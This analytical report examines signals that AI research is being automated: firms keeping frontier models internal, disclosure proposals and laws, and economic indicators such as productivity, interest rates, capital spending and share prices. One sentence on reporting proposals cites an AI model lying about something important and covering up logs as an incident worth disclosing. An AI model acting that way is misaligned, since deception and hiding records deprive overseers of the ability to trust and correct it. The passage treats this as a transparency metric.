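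No company seems to have had a large enough lead in 2026 to keep its best model to itself for half a year without risking losing customers to several rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leader was at most two months ahead. Even the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January, according to Epoch AI.

A company can keep its best model private and still sell new ones. One participant expected developers to train a large model, withhold it, and use its outputs to train cheaper models for customers, a process called distillation. Withholding the large model also stops competitors from distilling it.

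### What would change their minds

In 22 of the interviews, participants discussed what they would expect to see before AI research is automated, or what would change their views. Coding ability came up eight times. One professor proposed a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, and others pointed to METR's time horizons, including a threshold of 40 hours. Demonstrations that AI can do a kind of research at all, even unreliably, came up five times. One example was training a seven-billion-parameter model almost unaided.

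Higher productivity and direct measurements of AI's help to researchers each came up three times, and one participant suggested a tenfold increase as the threshold. Two people named companies keeping models internal as a milestone before the interviewer raised the subject. One of them, a forecasting researcher, said that if very advanced systems were used only internally, it would indicate a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI's abilities.

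AI has since come much closer to several of these milestones, including the 40-hour horizon and, if Cotra's guess about Anthropic is right, the tenfold increase. Participants who meant what they said should now take automated AI research more seriously, regardless of how companies handle releases.

### What companies have held back

Companies were withholding models long before AI could do much research. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023.

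The most prominent case of early 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The public first heard of the model in March through a data leak. On April 7, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to use in finding and fixing security flaws. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it restricted access because the software industry needed time to prepare.

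Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public on June 9. The company said it had become more confident in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). These safeguards block answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and pass most of those requests to an older, weaker model. Vetted partners got a separate version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the release, so it also had a commercial reason to show investors a new product.

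Google took a similar approach. In July, Google DeepMind limited a small cybersecurity model to governments and trusted partners to give defenders a head start over attackers (Google DeepMind 2026). On October 28, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and gave it first to some cyber defenders (Pogorelec 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors*). The model led a prominent AI ranking while almost nobody could use it, according to Constantin (2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Google made it generally available 13 days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

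OpenAI's mathematical results came from a model that it had not released even to partners, as far as its announcements show. The company wrote that it began working on the Millennium Prize problems on September 1 partly because of a "step change in performance of our internal model" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Four days later, the model solved the one about the equations for fluid motion. The model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship at the time (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*).

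On October 6, OpenAI published hundreds more results from an internal model, apparently the same one. Constantin (2026) counts 722 papers in *OpenAI maths release*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was "working to responsibly release the model". Anthropic had also publicized a result from an unreleased model. In August, a Claude research model made progress toward the Riemann hypothesis by raising a lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题*.

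Over the same months, companies were releasing new public models quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. This pace suggests that OpenAI still cared about customers. But OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, so that release made existing abilities cheaper without improving on the best public model. OpenAI had a model better than GPT-6 Astra throughout those weeks, so the number of releases is a poor measure of how much a company is holding back.

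### The gap in months

The clearest measure would be the time between most of a company's staff getting access to a model and the public getting access. Outsiders usually don't know when staff got access, only when the company announced the model or first mentioned using it, so most of the gaps in the table are minimums.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | November 2019 | At least 9 months |
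| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | At least 6 months |
| Claude Mythos class | March 2026 | June 9, 2026, with safeguards | At least 2 months |
| OpenAI's mathematical model | September 1, 2026 | Unclear | At least 5 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | 13 days to 4 months |

9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported in late July that Google was working on the "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for its next generation of models. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, so if Carbon came from that run, Google had the finished model for at most about four months before the public did.

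If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is the mathematical model or a successor at least as capable, OpenAI's gap was between two and three months. If Astra is weaker, the gap had passed three months by early December. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Astra the company's "new frontier model", which is consistent with either case.

In these few cases, the gaps have not grown longer in calendar time and, if anything, have shortened since GPT-4. But models now improve more each month. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months over the longer period and about every 3.6 months recently. Six months at the old pace and three months at the new one both multiply the horizon by about 1.8, so a three-month delay in late 2026 leaves the public about as far behind, by this measure, as GPT-4's six-month delay did.

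Faster development also means that companies more often have a better model than the one they sell, even if their release policies stay the same. Suppose a company finishes an improved model every three months and tests each one for two months before release. It will have a better unreleased model two-thirds of the time. If it finishes one every two months, it will always have one. An announcement that an unreleased model has done something impressive is therefore unsurprising by itself. How long the company withholds the model, and how much better it is than the released one, would be more informative.

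### Other reasons to hold back a model

Companies might withhold a model for reasons unrelated to being close to a sharp shift. The reasons often overlap but lead to somewhat different behavior.

| Reason | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Defenders get access first, and a public version arrives with safeguards |
| Scarce computing power | Waiting lists and usage limits, which ease as new data centers open |
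| Cost of running the model | A very high price, or a release once the model is cheaper to run |
| Fear of copying | Smaller models on sale while the full one stays private |
| Publicity | Announcements of what the model can do, soon followed by a release |
| Research advantage | Little or no news of the model, no outside users, and more computing power for research at customers' expense |

Mythos Preview and Carbon fit the first row well. Both companies gave early access to people who fix security flaws, and both released a model to the public within months. Google's program for defenders has more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, which suggests that the company isn't trying to keep its model's abilities secret.

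OpenAI's mathematical model is harder to classify. Publicity explains some of OpenAI's behavior, since a company that wanted to hide a research advantage would be unlikely to publish 722 papers. The average result in the October release took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI already sells, so running costs explain less than one might expect. But the work on the fluid equations took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours, so the most impressive uses may still be too expensive to offer widely.

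Some delays mean only that a model isn't ready. For example, Google missed a planned June launch for Gemini 3.5 Pro and kept testing it with partners, according to 9to5Google. An outsider who treated every late release as a warning would have included this delay.

Even when a company withholds a model for safety, its own researchers can keep using it. In the same month that Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly, it was measuring how much the model could speed up the company's training code. Such private use could help bring about a sharp shift, but the delay in release doesn't show that the company is close to one.

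### How informative the signal is

In the interviews, 10 of the 20 participants expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, or 16 if all the qualified answers count. These counts aren't probabilities, so they are only a very rough guide to how often companies would hold back models if a sharp shift were near. They do suggest that even informed people don't consider secrecy certain.

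Companies probably also hold models back fairly often when no shift is near, since OpenAI did so with GPT-2 and GPT-4 and no sharp shift followed soon after. The list of cases can't provide a rate because it includes only delayed models. But if some leading developer would be withholding a better model in 70% of worlds with no shift coming, even a hit rate of 80% would give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Seeing the signal would then raise a 20% forecast to about 22%.

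A narrower signal would be more informative. One example is a company keeping a general-purpose model from all outside users for more than six months, giving no convincing safety reason, and moving computing power from customers to research. If this happened in 30% of worlds with a shift coming and 4% of worlds without one, the ratio would be 7.5, enough to raise the same forecast to 65%. Its absence would lower the forecast only to about 15%, because most shifts would arrive without it. These percentages are guesses, but the false alarm rate should be much lower because ordinary caution and publicity rarely lead to all three together.

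No case in the public record up to December 2026 clearly meets that description. Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Fable 5.2's ability to speed up AI development comes closest in one respect, because it withholds from the public some of the ability that matters most for research. A company would do this if it wanted to protect its lead or if it feared that others would use the model to accelerate AI recklessly. Either way, the decision suggests that Anthropic considers the ability valuable or dangerous enough to restrict, so it is a more informative signal than a delay of a few weeks for security testing.

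The narrower signal is also much harder to detect. A company that kept its best model secret would look to outsiders like a company that had no such model. Leaks may help, as they did with Mythos, but Cotra doubts that rumors at San Francisco parties can influence policy in Washington, London or Brussels the way an official, undisputed figure could.

### Making the gap visible

Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores every three months. This would reveal much of the gap between internal and public models, and companies don't treat such scores as especially sensitive. She would accept reports when models are released instead if companies also guaranteed that internal models would never be too far ahead of public ones.

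Scores alone would not be enough, because people don't agree on which score would justify alarm. Cotra would also like companies to report how much they delegate to AI, how fast they are gaining research insights, and their worst incidents of AI misbehavior, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs. She considers measurements showing faster discovery the clearest sign, though they would come late.

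Companies have good reasons to resist publishing this. Reporting a very fast pace could prompt competitors to copy them, reporting a slow one could discourage investors, and safety incidents are embarrassing. One compromise is for companies to report to a third party that publishes only an industry average, but Cotra notes that with so few companies, people could guess who reported what. Suppose three companies report how much AI speeds up their research and the published average is 2. A company whose own figure is 1.5 can work out that the other two average 2.25. If only two companies reported, each could work out the other's exact figure.

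Another option is confidential reporting to a government body. Mogensen and Stockton compare this to a central bank collecting confidential data from financial institutions to judge the risk to the whole system. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, once worked at an Australian agency that could demand almost any document from any company. Governments already see some models before release. Google entered Carbon in a voluntary US testing process, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

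Cotra thinks that this would be better than no reporting but much worse than publication. Nobody yet knows which indicators matter most, so she wants many researchers to analyze the data and argue about it. An agency with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret the evidence quickly enough or be confident enough to raise an alarm, and others might not believe the alarm if it did. She thinks it would be powerful if a well-known skeptic, such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, examined the data and publicly changed his mind, which can't happen if only officials see the data.

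Confidentiality could produce better information, because a company is likely to be more candid about its research methods and failures if its competitors won't read the answers. Publication could also intensify the race many people fear, since a company that learned it was behind might cut back on safety work to catch up. METR's report on Anthropic shows both sides of the trade-off, since METR saw evidence that Anthropic then redacted from the report.

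Whether to disclose information publicly or confidentially can depend on its type. Regularly publishing internal scores would be a relatively small burden on companies and would show whether the gap was growing. Details of research methods are more useful to competitors, so the case for showing them only to an auditor or agency that can publish its conclusions is stronger. Field and colleagues found that almost all their participants favored some form of transparency but were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response if crossed.

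Two American state laws partly cover models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which must cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of models. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law requires a public report on an individual model only when the company releases it to others.

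New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the California law. Officials could therefore learn about an internal model if it were involved in an incident, but they might not learn about one that improved quickly without causing an incident. Cotra proposes that companies publish their highest internal scores on a schedule, which neither law requires.

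## Economic statistics and market prices

Economic statistics and market prices are public, unlike evidence from inside AI companies. Official statistics mostly record changes after they happen. Market prices reflect what investors expect, so they could move years earlier, but their reliability depends on the investors' judgment.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what economists should see if information technology were about to make growth accelerate without limit. He set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth above 20% a year.

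Cheap computing alone can't produce such growth, because most production also needs labor, energy and materials. Its effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and those other inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts toward information as information gets cheaper. If it is below 1, spending shifts toward the inputs that improve slowly, which then hold the economy back.

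Nordhaus's main model has two inputs, labor and a kind of capital that keeps improving. Output grows at this rate:

*g*(output) = *a* × (*g*(quality of capital) + *g*(amount of capital)) + (1 − *a*) × *g*(labor)

Each *g* is a growth rate, and *a* is capital's share of income. With an elasticity above 1, *a* rises toward 1 and labor stops limiting growth. Higher output pays for more capital, which is also improving, so growth keeps accelerating. In Nordhaus's example, capital improves by 10% a year, labor is constant and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes about 70 years to exceed the range of his chart. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore leaves out AI speeding up AI research, which could make growth accelerate sooner.

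Nordhaus derived seven tests, one about consumer spending and six about production, and applied them to American data up to about 2014.

| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods that are getting cheaper | A slight shift the other way | Failed |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Average of 1.3% a year since 1949, declining slightly | Failed |
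| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Relative to wages, prices fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s but 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital per unit of output fell slightly | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% of private capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Passed |
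| Wages grow faster | Real wage growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Failed |

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two tests that passed. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital's share reaches 80%. At its rate of increase since 2000, the share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and repeated this in the version published in 2021.

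New data barely change the first date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labor's share of output in nonfarm businesses at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3% for capital. In Nordhaus's data, capital's share in that sector was rising by 0.42 percentage points a year. At that pace, capital's share would reach 80% around 2104.

But a straight line is poorly suited to dating an acceleration, and Nordhaus himself called the projection primitive. In his model, the ratio of capital's share to labor's grows with effective capital per worker (its amount times its quality) raised to the power of 0.2. For capital's share to rise from 47.3% to 80%, effective capital per worker must therefore grow about 1,800-fold. This would take about 61 years at 13% growth a year, but less than 11 if effective capital per worker doubled every year. Computing power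 for AI has grown faster than that, but it is a small part of all capital, and buildings and vehicles have not improved nearly as fast. The dates around 2100 therefore depend on the disputed assumption that AI will not change the trend.

### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it rated 12 indicators. Capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research gave strong evidence of a transformation. Four indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation, gave mild evidence. The other six, including growth in output and productivity, were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

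Its method compares each indicator with the range likely if that indicator's trend had gone flat in 2010. A reading in the top 20% of that range counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5% as strong evidence. Six of the 12 indicators reached the top 20%, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the trends had gone flat and the indicators were independent.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because several of the indicators overlap and an indicator can score highly just by continuing an old upward trend. Both of the strong ratings are for such trends. Capital's share of income was already rising in the early 2000s, so it would probably keep rising with or without transformative AI. The likelihood ratio for a continued rise is therefore near 1.

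The lab also dropped one of the tests that Nordhaus's data had failed. He expected capital to grow much faster than output, but in a highly automated economy each machine might produce ever more, which would lower the ratio of capital to output. His test of capital goods prices has a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that the data center boom has pushed up the price of memory chips. Under Nordhaus's test, more expensive capital is evidence against a singularity, even when a rush to build AI is what raised the price.

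### Growth, productivity and the labor share

| Measure | Latest reading | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, nonfarm businesses | Up 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Lags AI's adoption |
| GDP growth | 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter | Lags adoption, but coincides with the building of data centers |
| Employee compensation | 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter | Lags automation |
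| Effect of data center building on GDP | About 0.3% by the third quarter | Leads the use of the new computing power |

The GDP and productivity figures have already been revised upward. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported the government's first estimate of GDP growth, 3.4%, and Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported the revised figure, 4.3%. The yearly rise in output per hour was first estimated at 2.1%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and revised to 2.4% on December 8. The same revision raised productivity growth within the quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

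A single quarter's productivity growth is weak evidence about AI, because one revision can move the figure by 1.3 percentage points. Growth over longer periods is steadier. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered to about its long-run average, which is little sign of a new industrial revolution.

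AI may not have caused much of the productivity recovery, which Carollo and colleagues think mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers one possible explanation. Companies that keep more staff than they need during a downturn can later produce the same output with fewer hours, which raises output per hour without new technology. Through 2025, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew at nearly the same pace.

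*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' pay and benefits make up less than half of national income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labor's share, which covers only nonfarm businesses, is also at its lowest since records began in 1947. But labor's share can fall because of high profit margins as well as automation, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year. To tell these causes apart, economists could check whether labor's share is falling fastest in the industries that use AI most.

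Building data centers affects GDP before anyone uses them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went to imports, which don't add to GDP, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending by people made wealthier by rising share prices brought the total to about 0.6%.

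A year earlier, Furman had calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, according to Fortune (2025). This seemed to show something very different, but the 92% figure doesn't estimate what would have happened without the investment. As Furman pointed out at the time, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. The later estimate allows for some of these effects, but Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to any change.

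Spending on data centers shows demand for them, but it doesn't measure what AI does once they are running. Furman sees possible signs of productivity gains from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures may be what we should expect at this stage. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) makes this argument about general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganize work to benefit from such a technology, and official statistics mostly don't count this investment as output.

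Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a week. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the work around AI, so output falls to 90. Once they have finished, all 100 workers make 120 units a week. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third, although the lasting gain is 20%. A graph of productivity over time dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like the letter J.

*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that the United States was entering the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve. Carollo and colleagues found that the pickup began before generative AI spread, which counts against this view. The J-curve is also hard to test, because it predicts slow productivity growth at first and fast growth later, so either can seem to support it. Anyone using it as evidence should say beforehand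 when the upturn will come and which industries will have it first.

The J-curve makes productivity a poor early warning even if AI proves transformative. If measured gains trail AI's abilities by two years, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, horizons will grow about a hundredfold before the gains appear.

### Jobs

Employment data for particular groups of workers could change sooner than national totals. An employer who expects AI to do junior work can stop hiring juniors well before laying anyone off, so young people may be affected first.

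*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare employment across occupations according to how much of the work AI could do. After generative AI came into wide use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not decline similarly.

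The 13% figure is adjusted for shocks that hit a whole company, such as a fall in its sales. Shocks that hit particular occupations are harder to rule out. For example, technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and might have cut back on junior programmers even without AI. The timing fits both AI and the rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark. Their results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

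The two studies can both be right. A 13% fall among the youngest workers might hardly change the average for a whole occupation, and Danish employers may have responded differently. The Danish survey was also done before AI agents could do long tasks. A 3% time saving is too small to detect in national statistics. If half of all workers saved that much time and used it as productively as the rest of their working hours, output per hour would rise by about 1.5% in total over several years.

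Later evidence has not settled the matter. By mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues saw some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but described the overall effects as small and mixed. Most companies were still using AI lightly or not at all. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a monthly "Canaries Dashboard" built on the ADP data, which should make it easier to tell whether the decline among young workers spreads to older ones. If it does, the decline among young workers would be one of the few advance signals found in labor statistics.

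### Real interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that bond markets would show whether investors expected transformative AI, because expecting either a boom or a catastrophe should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and many will want to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher real rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they don't expect to live to spend the money.

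The standard formula for the first effect is:

*r* = *ρ* + *γ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, and *γ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone became certain that growth would jump to 30% a year eight years from now, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise to about 8.6%.

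Chow and colleagues found in data from many countries that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. Because those rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

However, the signal is weak when investors merely think a boom is possible. In the same example, a 20% chance of the boom raises the ten-year yield only from 3% to about 3.9%, because the bond would still be valuable in the other 80% of cases. Even a 20% chance of extinction would raise the yield only to about 5.2%. Government borrowing or a new inflation scare could easily move yields by one percentage point, so moderate real rates don't show that investors consider transformative AI unlikely.

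There are other reasons for doubt:

- If most of the gains from AI go to a few people, the rest have no reason to save less. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.
- Building data centers takes a great deal of borrowed money. This can raise rates even if nobody expects growth of 30%.
- Bond investors may not have thought about AI carefully. A trader who thinks they are wrong can bet on higher rates, but could lose money for years while waiting and could never collect on a bet on extinction.

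*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests the argument using US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, this means investors responded to the releases by expecting less growth or assigning less probability to extreme outcomes. The sample is small, and other news moved yields in the same weeks, but the result is not what one would expect if each new model were convincing investors that a boom was near.

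The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated ten-year real rates as neutral in an earlier version of its tracker and as mild evidence by July 2026, when they were elevated but within their historical range. Furman's analysis offers a simpler explanation than expectations of a singularity. The AI boom added demand to an economy already running at capacity, and central banks raise rates in that situation.

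### Capital spending

The companies building AI are betting far more heavily on it than bond investors seem to be. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

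Wachter and Wachter try to infer what the companies must believe. They argue that spending on this scale risks bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, the economy occasionally has a productivity boom, and the planned investment makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That would be an enormous change for one sector but would not by itself transform the world economy.

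The calculation assumes that companies maximize their value and have judged the odds well. Sarma and colleagues similarly treat capital spending as a set of informed bets by people with something to lose. These people know more than outsiders about their models and customers, but a bet can be sensible even if it will probably fail. A data center that would earn ten times its cost with transformative AI, and nothing without it, is worth building if the chance of transformative AI is above 10%. A company may also build because it fears losing its existing business to a rival that builds.

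Past investment booms show that investors' expectations can differ widely from a technology's actual progress. Furman calculates that spending on data centers and their equipment, at about 2.5% of GDP, already exceeds spending during the telecom and fiber boom of the late 1990s. Investors in that boom were right that internet traffic would soar, but many lost their money because companies had built too much too soon.

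Capital spending is more directly useful as a leading indicator because it determines how much computing power will be available a year or two later, whether or not investors are right about profits. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, with debt financing a growing share. If lenders pulled back, growth in computing power would slow, and dates forecast by extending its recent trend would be too early.

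### Share prices

Share prices rose with the spending. Furman attributes about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch to seven companies. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

AI shares then fell sharply. On November 5, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

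None of these worries was about AI's abilities, which were improving quickly. Anthropic released its record-breaking Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the crash.

A simple formula for the value of a share shows how prices can fall so far while the technology advances:

price = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

*D* is next year's dividend, *r* is the return investors demand, and *g* is the expected growth rate of dividends. If *r* is 7% and *g* is 4%, the share is worth about 33 times the dividend. If *r* rises to 8%, it is worth 25 times the dividend, a quarter less. A change of one percentage point in investors' views about interest rates or profits can therefore lower share prices by as much as the chip makers' shares fell that autumn.

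The formula also shows why transformative AI might not raise share prices. Faster growth would raise *g*, but Chow and colleagues argue that it would also raise *r*. Competition could also pass most of the benefits on to customers, as it did with many earlier technologies, so AI could transform the economy without making its builders very profitable.

A fall in share prices can affect the other statistics too. Furman estimates that if the data center boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. AI's economic effect would then seem to be fading to someone watching only GDP, even if the models had improved.
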